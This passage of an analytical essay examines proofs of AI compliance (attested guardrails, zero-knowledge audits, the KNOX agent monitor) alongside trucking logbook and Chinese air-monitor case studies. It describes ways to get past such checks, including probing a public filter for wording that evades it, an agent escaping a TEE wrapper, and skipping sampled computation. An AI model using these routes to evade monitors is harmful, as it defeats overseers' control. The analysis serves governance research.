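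Gabbay writes that a certificate proves only that an action satisfies the encoded predicate, not that the predicate "reflects safety, legal, operational, or ethical requirements". Gabbay calls this the specification gap and writes that it "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". Closing it is a job for governance and risk management. A certificate also does not prove that the compiler has no bugs, so an error in translating the policy could produce valid proofs of the wrong statement.

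Some provable rules are important. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the policies in three benchmarks for specialised agents and found that simple checks could enforce many of their security and safety requirements, usually at little cost. One such check blocks every other tool until the agent has confirmed the user's identity. A rule like that can prevent real harm, and a machine can verify it exactly. The paper acknowledges that its count depends on its own judgement of what such checks can do. The count also does not show how much of the total risk lies in the requirements that no simple check can enforce.

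### Proof that a filter ran

Many safety policies cannot be written as a few lines of arithmetic, so developers rely on a guardrail, a separate program that inspects an agent's messages or actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Users of an online agent cannot see whether its developer has switched the guardrail on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware attestation to show users whether the guardrail is on.

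The developer places the guardrail inside a wrapper, a public program through which all the agent's messages must pass, and loads the wrapper into a TEE. The hardware takes a fingerprint *m* of the wrapper's code. Only then does the developer load the agent, which stays private and has no fingerprint. When a user sends a message *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail to get a response *r* and calculates

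d = H(x, r),

where H is a hash function as in a signed log. The hardware signs a document that contains both *m* and *d*. The user confirms that the signature is genuine, that *m* matches the fingerprint of the public code, and that *d* matches the message and response in the chat. These checks take about five milliseconds.

Jin and colleagues tried to defeat the system by altering a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The checks caught every change. The guardrail and the agent's responses took 25 to 38 percent longer inside the TEE. The rented computer cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, an 18.5-fold increase, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the TEE's memory. Even so, the extra 18 cents an hour may be a small expense for a business that charges for its agent.

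One of the guardrails in the experiments was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, it flagged 54 percent of the unsafe items. The other 46 percent would pass the filter, each with a valid proof that the filter had run. About four in ten of the items it flagged were safe. A second guardrail, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81 percent of false claims.

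Attestation did not cause these errors and cannot correct them, but it makes the published error rate useful. A proof shows users which filter ran, so they can look up how well it performs. Without that proof, users can't apply a published recall of 0.54 to an agent, because its developer may have left the filter off. Attestation does harm if users see the proof and never look up the recall.

Jin and colleagues warn developers against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They point out that the filter makes ordinary mistakes and that its code has to be public, which lets a dishonest developer privately search for wording that gets past it. The developer of a financial news agent could do this, mislead readers with bad advice, and still show them a valid proof. The agent could also attack from inside the TEE if a flaw in the wrapper let it run its own commands there. In the experiments,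 an outside service ran Llama Guard 3, so the attestation covered the program that called the service but not the classification itself. Users have to decide whether to trust that service.

Keeping scoring rules secret makes them harder to game, but it also prevents the people being scored from judging them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes an attested system for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. The agency hides the rules from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their proposals to the model instead of improving the science, but an auditor can still confirm that the agency applied the declared version. Applicants must therefore rely on the auditor, and Bicakci stresses that the attestation certifies the model, rules and input, but not the quality of the decision.

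### Who chooses the filter

To reduce the remaining risks, Jin and colleagues advise users to demand proof of a "best-practice" guardrail. They expect researchers to decide what counts as best practice through shared benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system. They assume that most users will trust the researchers' judgement rather than evaluate a guardrail themselves.

This division of labour is sensible, and open code lets anyone repeat the tests, but ceremonial conformity could return here. A developer who ran the recommended filter could cite expert opinion as well as a cryptographic proof, and would have little reason to mention the 460 items. If a filter stayed on the list because many companies already used it, that would bring back Wijen's trade-off between compliance and results.

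If the community publishes each filter's recall on recent attacks alongside its list of approved filters, users and regulators can ask for a better filter as well as a valid proof. With only the list, they can tell whether an agent has a valid proof but not how well its filter works. Jin and colleagues report weak figures for the filters they tested, but they do not say how weak a filter has to be before it stops being best practice.

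### Audits and regulatory sandboxes

Other systems extend proof from single messages to auditing and regulation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKMLOps, a framework that organises zero-knowledge proofs into a repeatable audit. In the paper's example, a bank must show that its credit-risk scores come from an approved model without revealing the model. The bank publishes a commitment to the model and its settings, then proves that this model produced a particular score from data on an approved list. The auditor combines the proof with other evidence, such as where the data came from, before issuing a certificate.

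The proof applies only to the model the bank committed to, so a dishonest bank could keep the approved model for audits and use a different one to decide on loans. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with hardware attestation of the live service. They also say that such an audit shifts trust rather than removing it. The auditor no longer has to trust the bank to be honest about the calculation, but does have to trust the cryptography and the procedure that ties the proof to the right files.

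Regulators may get their own version of these tools. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies test AI systems under supervision, but does not specify the technology. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a prototype for AI agents that uses TEEs. One language model, the planner, reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls, the permitted computer operations and the applicable privacy laws. A monitor then compares each action the agent attempts with this plan, blocks deviations, and records each decision in a tamper-evident log that several regulators can check independently.

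Most of the checks are mechanical, such as whether a tool call is identical to the next one in the plan. In tests with three models, these checks blocked every deviation and allowed every permitted action. Some operations happen inside a tool, where the monitor cannot detect them, so the operating system had to block those. The prototype itself added less than one percent to the running time, not counting the overhead of using a TEE.

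Exact comparison of tool calls cannot settle every question of privacy law. A hospital, for example, may be allowed to send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company. KNOX therefore asks another language model to judge whether a disclosure complies with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation or HIPAA, the American law on health records. Depending on which model acted as the agent, the judge blocked between 81.8 and 100 percent of illegal disclosures and allowed 90 to 96 percent of legal ones. Duddu and colleagues describe the judge's accuracy as "empirically evaluated and not proven". The attestation shows which judge ran and what it decided, but not whether the decision was correct.

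Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could approve an agent for release if the monitor blocks less than a set share of its actions. This would be easy to verify but risky to rely on alone. A judge that misses illegal disclosures blocks fewer actions, which makes the agent look safer. Two agents with the same share of blocked actions could also differ greatly in the violations that got through. Regulators would need to test the judge separately on cases where people had already settled the right answer, as Duddu and colleagues recommend. Regulators should scrutinize the planner too, because an agent that follows a bad plan exactly passes the mechanical checks.

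### The cost of proving a large model's answer

All the hardware methods require trust in the chip maker or cloud company. Duddu and colleagues do not cover attacks by people with physical access to the machine, and they cite recent attacks that extracted secrets by intercepting its memory. Zero-knowledge proofs do not require this trust, but until recently they were far too slow for large models. In April 2026 Bicakci still judged them to require too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

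Even for small models, proving an output can take far longer than computing it. Scaramuzza and colleagues needed about 0.6 seconds to prove one output of a simple statistical model that runs in about five millionths of a second, which is more than 100,000 times as long. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, an earlier system for language models, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (word fragments). Generating them took less than a tenth of a second, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long.

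By November 2026, the ratio of proving time to computing time had fallen below 100 for much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computation of a 32-billion-parameter model on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds, using one graphics processor. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. At public rental prices, the 4,096-token proof cost 6.4 cents, so a million of them would cost about $64,000. An auditor could afford to check a sample of answers at that price, but few companies would want to pay it for every message. Proving only the filter could cost less, since a filter is often much smaller than the model it checks.

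Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters, so he or she recommends Sable for models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the parameters and has proved outputs of a 400.7-billion-parameter model. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs take about 71 to 93 times as long as a commercial system needs to process the same input. The two ratios have different baselines, so they do not establish which system is faster.

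Both systems also produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Commercial systems use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles at once. A proof needs exact integers, so both systems use an integer version of the model. In one test, Sable's integer version and the original had the same most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. A company could serve the integer version and prove exactly what its customers received, with some loss of accuracy. If it kept serving the original, the proof would cover the integer version and not the model that wrote the answer.

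Song tries to avoid the substitution by recording the commercial system as it runs and proving a random sample of its steps, within a tolerance for rounding. Sampling saves work but allows some cheating. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half the computation in a category, or replace just under half the tokens in an answer, and still pass. Lowering the limit from one half to one tenth would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

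### Execution, adequacy and coverage

These systems differ technically, but they all establish execution, meaning that a particular program or model processed a particular input, and integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the result or the record since. Both facts are valuable, and the auditor with fifty files lacked them. The tampering tests suggest that a company would find either fact very hard to fake without breaking the hardware or the cryptography.

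Judging whether the rule is adequate requires evidence about its results. Shin mentions a medical procedure that had such evidence, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. In a study of 7,688 patients at eight hospitals, complications fell from 11 to 7 percent after surgical teams adopted the checklist, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Researchers had to count the patients who came to harm to get these figures, which they could not have learned from even a perfect record that every team had read out every item. For a chatbot's filter, the equivalent would be a count of harmful answers that reached users, taken from a source other than the filter.

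A separate problem is that a proof covers only the events for which somebody produced one. FlashProve's default policy checks a single token per proof, while an optional policy checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Jin and colleagues' demonstration agent supplies its attestation when a user asks for it. Proposals to prove how much computing power went into training a model face a similar problem with undeclared computers.

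A regulator can require a proof for every action, but to check that none are missing, it needs an independent count of the actions. If an agent pays invoices, the regulator can find any payment without a proof by checking the bank statement. If the agent is a chatbot, the company usually keeps the only full record of what it sent. A million valid proofs could cover all of the chatbot's answers or a tenth of them, and the regulator couldn't tell which from the proofs alone.

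## Electronic logs of truck drivers' hours

The American trucking industry has an independent count of the harm, which the chatbot's regulator lacks, because the authorities record serious truck crashes regardless of what the driver's log contains. Since December 2017, nearly all semi-trucks in the United States have had to carry an electronic logging device (ELD), which records when the truck is moving. Researchers can therefore check whether better evidence of compliance made the roads safer.

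### From paper to engine data

Federal hours-of-service rules are meant to keep tired drivers off the road by limiting truck drivers to 11 hours of driving and 14 hours on duty before a long rest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that up to 20 percent of bus and large-truck crashes involve fatigued drivers. For decades drivers recorded their own hours on paper. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) describes it as common knowledge that drivers could easily misstate their hours and often did.

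An electronic logging device (ELD) automatically records driving time using data from the engine. Drivers and companies can make limited edits, but the device keeps the original record. In its final rule, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (2015) forecast that requiring ELDs would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

In one of its two estimates, FMCSA put the mandate's benefits at about $3.0 billion a year and its cost at $1.8 billion. Only $572 million of the benefits came from avoided crashes, and the rest came from less paperwork. The safety benefits alone would have covered about a third of the cost. Electronic evidence can therefore be worth its cost to an industry and its regulator even if it does little for safety.

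The safety forecast assumed that the devices would make drivers obey the limits, that obeying would make them less tired, and that they would then crash less. An ELD provides evidence only about the first assumption. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), a study by Virginia Tech researchers, cautions that the link between hours and fatigue is "not so clear-cut". Fatigue also depends on the time of day, the quality of sleep and how long the driver has been awake. A log can therefore show full compliance even if the driver lay awake through ten hours off duty and then drove all night.

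The device does not record all of a driver's work. Drivers still enter loading and waiting time themselves, so companies have to keep up to eight supporting documents a day, such as receipts and dispatch records. The National Academies report that drivers have a reason to log waiting time as off duty, because this leaves them more hours for paid driving under the weekly limit. The log would then understate the driver's working hours even though it recorded the truck's movements accurately.

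### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) is the main study of the mandate. It analyses four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed electronic logging devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study uses eight of these companies as a control group and compares them with smaller companies that had probably waited until the law required the devices. Bad weather or a busy year for freight should affect both groups, so a change that appears only among the smaller companies is more likely to come from the mandate.

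After the mandate, companies with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations, according to the University of Arkansas's summary of the article. The same companies had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Their crashes did not fall and may have risen. Scott and colleagues interpret this as displacement, an idea they take from criminology.

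*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier analysis by the same three researchers in the trade magazine MH&L News, used somewhat different measures. It separates a period of light enforcement, from 18 December 2017 to the end of March 2018, from the strict enforcement that began on 1 April, when penalties for driving without a device increased. Inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log, in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0 percent under light enforcement and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. Because the rate fell after each change in enforcement, these figures are good evidence that the mandate caused the improvement.

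The earlier analysis also compared weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018:

| Change from 2017 to 2018 | Owner-operators | Two to six trucks | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per week | +11.6% | Roughly the same rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |

These changes are unadjusted, and small companies could have had more accidents because more of them were on the road. After adjusting for freight volume, new company registrations and the number of inspections, the researchers found no improvement among small companies relative to large ones, but only "some evidence" of an increase in accidents. A working paper that Heavy Duty Trucking reported on found no significant change in small companies' accidents and a rise among larger ones. The evidence that the mandate caused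 more crashes is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it failed to deliver the promised reduction.

### Why drivers might hurry

Nearly all long-distance drivers are paid by the mile or the load. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles a day by driving for 12 hours at 60 miles an hour and writing down 11. An ELD holds the driver to 11 hours, or 660 miles, so at 50 cents a mile the driver loses $30 a day. The driver can earn it back by averaging about 65 miles an hour. A long wait at a warehouse adds to the pressure to speed, because it counts toward the 14-hour limit on duty time and most companies do not pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this displacement when two kinds of effort compete.

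If drivers speed to make up for shorter hours, other road users could easily be worse off. In a government study of 967 truck crashes, published in 2006, analysts judged that the truck was travelling too fast for the conditions in 22.9 percent of cases and that its driver was fatigued in 13 percent. The National Academies stress that these figures show which factors were present at the crash, not what caused it. The figures also don't measure how much danger an extra five miles an hour adds compared with an extra hour at the wheel.

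Pay is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. FMCSA does not collect data on how companies pay their drivers, so its records cannot show whether drivers paid by the mile sped up more than drivers paid by the hour. Nobody has run a randomised trial of the two pay methods among commercial truck drivers.

More enforcement could also explain the rise in unsafe-driving violations, but it would probably have raised the figure for large companies too, and theirs hardly moved. The US Department of Transportation has told Congress that electronic logs take officers less time to review and free them for other safety work. If officers used that time to catch more speeding, violations would rise even if nobody drove faster.

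Other research supports the idea that truck drivers respond to gaps in enforcement. Liang, an economist at Peking University, found that a truck's accident rate rises sharply just after a roadside inspection, because inspectors rarely stop the same truck again soon, so its driver becomes less careful. Liang estimates that this causes 1,803 additional accidents a year, nearly as many as FMCSA expected ELDs to prevent. Liang suggests making inspections less predictable.

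### Evidence on the other side

A study from before the mandate seems to contradict Scott and colleagues. *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices* (Hickman, Guo and colleagues, 2016) compared trucks with and without electronic logs at 11 companies, using records of 82,943 crashes over 15.6 billion miles. Trucks with electronic logs had 11.7 percent fewer crashes per mile and 53 percent fewer driving-related hours violations. The comparison accounted for the year, the company, the type of route and other safety equipment on the truck.

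The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hickman and colleagues counted minor crashes that companies need not report to the authorities. They found no statistically significant difference in federally recordable crashes, the kind that Scott and colleagues examined, or in fatigue-related crashes, although they had too few of either kind to rule out a benefit. Their data came mainly from large companies that had chosen to install the devices, whereas the mandate forced them on small companies that had not.

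Something other than the logs may explain part of the 11.7 percent. Preventable crashes, which a professional driver could and should have avoided, fell by only 5.1 percent, though they should have fallen most if the devices worked by keeping drivers alert. Equipped trucks may have differed in ways the study did not measure, such as their drivers' experience. The researchers knew of this risk and excluded a twelfth company because it had deliberately put the devices in new drivers' trucks.

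Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, also objected, telling the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began with the eight months after, so his "before" period includes more than three months in which the mandate already applied. An industry-wide total can also fall while the figure for small companies rises. Bryan did not dispute the findings on crashes.

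Bryan's comparison is less useful than his explanation, which is that companies often buy ELDs as part of a larger tracking system that also reports a truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when a manager can see their speed. *Labor under many eyes*, an essay published by the LPE Project, makes a similar but more critical point, describing the mandate as the backbone of wider corporate surveillance. An owner-operator has no such manager, so ELDs may discourage speeding in large fleets but encourage it among owner-operators. That would reconcile Bryan's figures with those of Scott and colleagues, though neither analysis tested it.

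Later national figures do not settle the dispute. FreightWaves, a trade news site, reported that the Department of Transportation could not tell Congress whether the mandate had improved safety. The share of driver inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19 percent in December 2017 to about 0.77 percent in December 2021. But the department said that new hours rules in 2020, exemptions during the COVID-19 pandemic and a new drug and alcohol database made it hard to isolate the effect of ELDs. FreightWaves also noted that the percentage of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 in 2018 to 5.07 in 2023. This looks like displacement, but both figures are from after the mandate began, so they cannot be used to compare speeding before and after it.

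Even without these complications, a national death count could not have confirmed the forecast. Crashes involving tractor-trailers and similar trucks killed about 3,300 people a year from 2016 to 2021. Saving 26 lives would reduce that number by less than one percent, a change that ordinary yearly variation could easily hide.

### How the industry and the regulator responded

According to Land Line's *A year later, a preliminary study says the ELD mandate hasn’t improved* (2019), the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association had opposed the mandate, arguing that more compliance would not mean more safety. After the first results came out, Heller and Sanner, two officials of the Truckload Carriers Association, said much the same in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*. They disputed press reports that the mandate's overarching goal had been to reduce crashes and speeding.

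This is close to the redefinition of goals that proof might encourage in AI. The mandate succeeded if its goal was accurate logs. But FMCSA had published a forecast of crashes, injuries and deaths, so critics could judge the mandate against it. Without that forecast, it would have been much easier to treat the fall in hours violations as the whole result.

Scott and colleagues urged regulators to reassess the mandate, and their earlier article suggested more flexible hours for small companies, which suffer most from delays at warehouses. FMCSA is now running two pilot programmes to test whether drivers with more control over their schedules drive more safely, according to its *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026). Monitoring or limiting speed as well as hours would address the displacement more directly. But FMCSA and its sister agency for road safety have withdrawn a proposal to require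 speed limiters on heavy vehicles, arguing that trucks slower than the surrounding traffic are a hazard.

### Devices that help drivers cheat

ELDs are harder to falsify than paper logs, but some manufacturers seem to have falsified logs for their customers. On 12 November 2026 FMCSA removed 133 devices from its list of registered models, the most it has ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and the manufacturers withdrew the other 12. Lockridge (2026) reports in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* that the agency alleged some providers ran a support line that erased driving time and created fake rest periods while the truck was on the road, and that others uploaded false logs during inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which reduced the hours a driver would have needed to cover the distance.

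Manufacturers certify their own devices, and FMCSA historically did not test the hardware or software before listing them, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The law requires a trucking company to use a listed device, whether or not it meets the standard, according to JD Supra's *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process*. A company could therefore comply with this part of the rule even if its device was designed to get around the rule.

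Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, reports researchers' warning that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software, so a flaw can survive under another brand name after FMCSA removes a device from its list. FMCSA has begun to compare new applications with its records of revoked devices. The American Trucking Associations want it to also require independent certification with continuing reviews, as FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) describes.

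An inspector who receives a convincing false log records no violation, so some of the measured improvement in compliance may come from drivers hiding violations better. Nobody knows how common the devices that allow this fraud were in 2018, when Scott and colleagues' data end.

Still, a falsified log can be useful to inspectors. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors, found that companies cited for tampering during a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026 had an estimated crash rate 55.7 percent higher than other companies, as Lockridge reported in December. The alliance warns that this is only a correlation, and a company that neglects its brakes may well falsify its logs too. But the finding gives inspectors a reason to look closely at a company with suspicious logs, even if making every company keep accurate logs does little to prevent crashes.

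### From truck drivers to AI companies

Displacement occurred in trucking because the rule cut into drivers' earnings and left them another way to make up the loss. Some AI rules would do the same. Suppose a regulator requires a pharmacist to approve every answer about doses before the medicines chatbot sends it, and to sign a log entry for each approval. The company earns money on each answer, so it asks its pharmacists to approve more answers an hour. The log would show that a pharmacist approved every answer, but the pharmacists would read them less carefully.

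A rule that only requires a filter to run creates less pressure of this kind, because the work is done by software rather than by a driver who may lose pay or hurry to get home. The extra computing may also cost little compared with what the company earns. The trucking results are therefore a better guide to rules that slow down a business or its staff than to rules that add a cheap automatic check.

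The difference between large and small trucking companies probably matters for AI too. A large developer may already monitor its systems closely and use its compliance data to find other problems. A small deployer may buy the cheapest approved compliance tool and recover the cost elsewhere. If regulators looked only at industry averages, the large companies' results could hide a decline among the small ones.

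Hardware attestation would prevent some of the fraud found in ELDs. It would expose a vendor that secretly changed an approved program, but not one whose program already allowed cheating when it was approved. Someone independent of the vendor therefore has to examine the program before it goes on the approved list, particularly when the vendor's customers are the companies that would profit from cheating. Regulators could also list the fingerprints of shared components, so that revoking a faulty one would affect every product that contained it.

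The evaluation is the hardest part to reproduce in AI. Speeding is illegal, and police were already recording it, so researchers could see unsafe driving rise as hours violations fell. If a chatbot company cut the time its pharmacists spent studying difficult conversations, it would break no rule, so there would be no violations to count. Scott and colleagues also needed a comparison group, for which they used companies that had adopted the devices early. If a regulator imposed a proof requirement on every AI company on the same day, without first counting harmful answers, it would have no baseline or control group.

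Nor does one case establish that tamper-resistant monitoring usually causes displacement, and automatic air pollution monitors in China offer a contrasting result.

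## Automatic air pollution monitors in China

Air pollution monitors measure the particles that people nearby breathe, which is very close to what clean-air rules aim to reduce, whereas a truck's electronic log records driving hours, which are only loosely related to crashes. When China replaced local officials' self-reported readings with automatic ones from monitoring stations, the new data exposed widespread falsification and probably led to cleaner air in some cities. But officials found ways to improve the readings without cleaning the air across the whole city.

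### Officials who reported their own results

China's central government sets targets for city leaders and promotes those who meet them. Economic growth counted most for a long time, but the government later made environmental targets a condition of promotion as well. Each city's environmental bureau collected its own pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. Officials could improve their figures by leaving out the worst hours or writing down lower numbers, whereas reducing pollution could mean restraining the factories that produced the growth.

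Public doubts about official air pollution readings grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings on Twitter. The embassy's readings were typically higher. The government adopted stricter air quality standards in 2012 and then built a national network of automatic monitors.

Stations in the network send their readings to the central government in real time, and a public website publishes them hourly. Software raises an alert when a station's readings are inconsistent with those of nearby stations. A valid daily figure now requires 20 hours of data instead of 12, which makes it harder to leave out a highly polluted afternoon. Cities joined in three waves, with deadlines in January 2013, January 2014 and November 2014.

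### What the switch revealed

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch as a natural experiment, a situation in which events outside the researchers' control create a fair comparison. They found the date when each of 123 cities automated its stations, 654 in all. Automating a station does not make the air dirtier, so a jump in the pollution readings on that date suggests that the earlier figures were false. The cities switched on different dates, so a single spell of bad weather could not explain a jump in all of them.

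The study examined PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average reading after the switch. Satellite estimates, which are based on how much sunlight the particles block, showed no jump. The stations kept their old PM10 equipment, so new instruments do not explain the change. The higher readings lasted through the following year. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and got a similar one when they handled the weather data differently.

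Cities could switch before their deadline, so an official might have picked a season when falling pollution would hide the jump. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that waited for the deadline.

Officials seem to have falsified mainly the readings for PM10, which more than 90 percent of the time determined the index that the central government used to judge cities. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent after the switch, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Not every city had cheated. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could examine separately, 33 showed a statistically significant increase in PM10. The increases tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities.

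Residents also responded. Searches for anti-haze masks on Baidu, China's largest search engine, tripled right after the switch. Searches for air filters rose by 28 percent in the published version of the study, according to Garnache and colleagues. The authorities were also telling the public more about air pollution at the time, so Greenstone and colleagues could not separate the effect of the higher readings from that of the publicity. They conclude that, either way, people had been buying too little protection. Accurate evidence can therefore help people even before any polluter changes what it does. A parent could likewise use an honest count of the medicines chatbot's dangerous answers to decide whether to ask it about doses.

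### From readings to enforcement

Accurate readings reduce pollution only if someone acts on them. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2020) studied the 177 cities that received their first monitors, 552 in total, in the third wave. They collected 55,000 records of penalties and other enforcement actions, and compared factories near a monitor with factories farther away in the same city.

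After the monitors arrived, factories within 10 kilometres of one were 60 percent more likely to face an enforcement action. The version published in 2024 gives a rise of 0.33 percentage points on an average of 0.46, or about 72 percent. La Nauze and Tan (2024) reproduced that result in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*. Officials also targeted enforcement better, punishing the heaviest polluters more strictly. They became more active in dry periods, when there is no rain to wash particles out of the air. Places without monitors showed no such pattern.

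Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks suggests that inspectors who spend more time on air pollution might neglect water pollution and solid waste. Axbard and Deng found no change in the enforcement of water and solid waste rules. They also point out that measuring the final result, rather than a step towards it, could reduce the risk that effort shifts away from unmeasured work. An official scored on air quality has less reason to neglect a method of cleaning the air just because that method isn't measured.

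Axbard and Deng estimated the effect on whole cities using the central government's formula for allocating monitors, which depended on a city's population and the size of its urban area. Similar cities on either side of a cutoff received different numbers of monitors. Each additional monitor increased enforcement by about 20 percent and reduced pollution across the city, as measured by satellite, by about 3 percent. The typical city had three monitors.

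Monitors had an effect only where the mayor was young enough to have a realistic chance of promotion, so these gains seem to have depended on ambition. Axbard and Deng found little sign that additional monitors made residents search more for information about pollution, so public pressure probably does not explain the result. The monitors worked because the central government used the readings to decide officials' careers. A regulator that collected accurate counts of a chatbot's dangerous answers but never acted on them could not expect a similar improvement.

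### Cleaning the air around the monitor

A mayor whose promotion depends on readings from a few monitors has the most to gain from cleaning the air near them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, using satellite estimates of fine particles from 2008 to 2017. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 percent lower than in unmonitored areas. Pollution in the two kinds of area had followed similar trends before automation. The reduction for cities as a whole was small and not statistically significant.

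Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly set out special measures near monitors, such as limits on coal and traffic. Satellites also detected less industrial heat and more humid air near the monitors. The humidity is consistent with officials spraying water to settle dust.

The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had falsified their data under the old system. When automation made the readings hard to falsify, some officials apparently turned to the next easiest way of lowering them, which was to cut pollution near the monitors. This is displacement, but it does less harm than when truck drivers speed to make up for lost hours, because people near a monitor breathe cleaner air. The reduction in pollution shrank with distance from the monitor and did not turn into an increase, so factories do not seem to have moved their pollution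 elsewhere.

The areas near monitors can also include much of a small city's population. Three circles with a radius of 3 kilometres cover about 85 square kilometres if they do not overlap, and the average urban area in Axbard and Deng's 177 cities was 47 square kilometres. But a Chinese city government also administers a large area outside the urban centre, and people there gained less. Yang and colleagues report that the benefits went disproportionately to richer, urban residents.

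The two studies reach different conclusions about whole cities, but they measured different changes. Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of automating the network across all three waves, while Axbard and Deng estimated the effect of giving a smaller city one more monitor. Both results could be right if officials concentrate their effort near the monitors when the network is sparse, and each new monitor leaves fewer places they can safely ignore.

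Cleaning only around the monitors also makes the readings less representative of the whole city. A central government that relied on the readings alone would overestimate the city's improvement and might promote the wrong officials. Yang and colleagues recommend combining the readings with satellite data, mobile monitors and reports from the public.

### Who runs the stations

Automatic transmission protects readings from being altered after the instrument produces them, but officials can still tamper with the air that enters the instrument. City environmental bureaus still operated the stations at first, and some abused this access. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers to filter out particles, and elsewhere they sprayed water near the sensors. The stations then transmitted readings that were accurate for the air reaching the instruments but did not represent the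 air that residents breathed.

In 2016 the environment ministry handed the stations to six private companies, which it chose and paid directly. Axbard and Deng found that the readings afterwards matched the satellite data more closely and that an additional monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution. They treat this comparison with caution because it rests on strong assumptions.

The new operators were not fully independent either. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examined other contracts that local governments awarded to the same six companies, mostly for monitoring in industrial zones and less urban areas. Among cities and companies that did business at some point between 2015 and 2018, the chance that a city would give such a contract to the company running the city's stations rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5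 percent. Most of the increase came from cities whose party secretary, the most powerful local official, was still young enough for promotion.

Once a city had signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by between 3.3 and 5 percent, but satellite estimates did not change. Fisman and colleagues conclude that the companies were returning a favour, perhaps by spraying water or by letting officials do so. The drop was smaller in rainy periods, when extra water would make less difference, which is consistent with this explanation. The evidence for collusion is statistical, and the cities that signed contracts were more polluted to begin with. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for readings to fall just after a contract when satellites show no improvement.

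Enforcement also shifted towards factories farther from the monitoring stations. After a contract, the chance of a penalty in a given quarter rose by 1.8 percentage points for factories 30 to 45 kilometres from a station and fell by about 0.4 points for those within 15 kilometres. The nearby factories were larger and dirtier on average. If officials could get good readings from a friendly operator, they had less reason to confront the factories that mattered most to the local economy.

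Among cities that started with high pollution, fine particles fell by 0.56 micrograms less in those that signed a contract with their operator than in those that did not. Axbard and Deng estimate the monitoring programme's average benefit at 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. Collusion could therefore have cancelled most or all of the benefit in the cities that signed, although this comparison is rough because the two studies cover different cities and years.

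AI companies could exploit both weaknesses. Hardware attestation can prove that an approved test ran on a set of conversations, but the result means little if the company chose the safest conversations, much as the officials in Xi'an controlled the air that reached the sampler. Even if the regulator pays an independent assessor, the assessor could hope to sell consulting to the developer it assesses. Fisman and colleagues suggest that the ministry could have restricted such side contracts, but note that this might have discouraged companies from bidding to run the stations.

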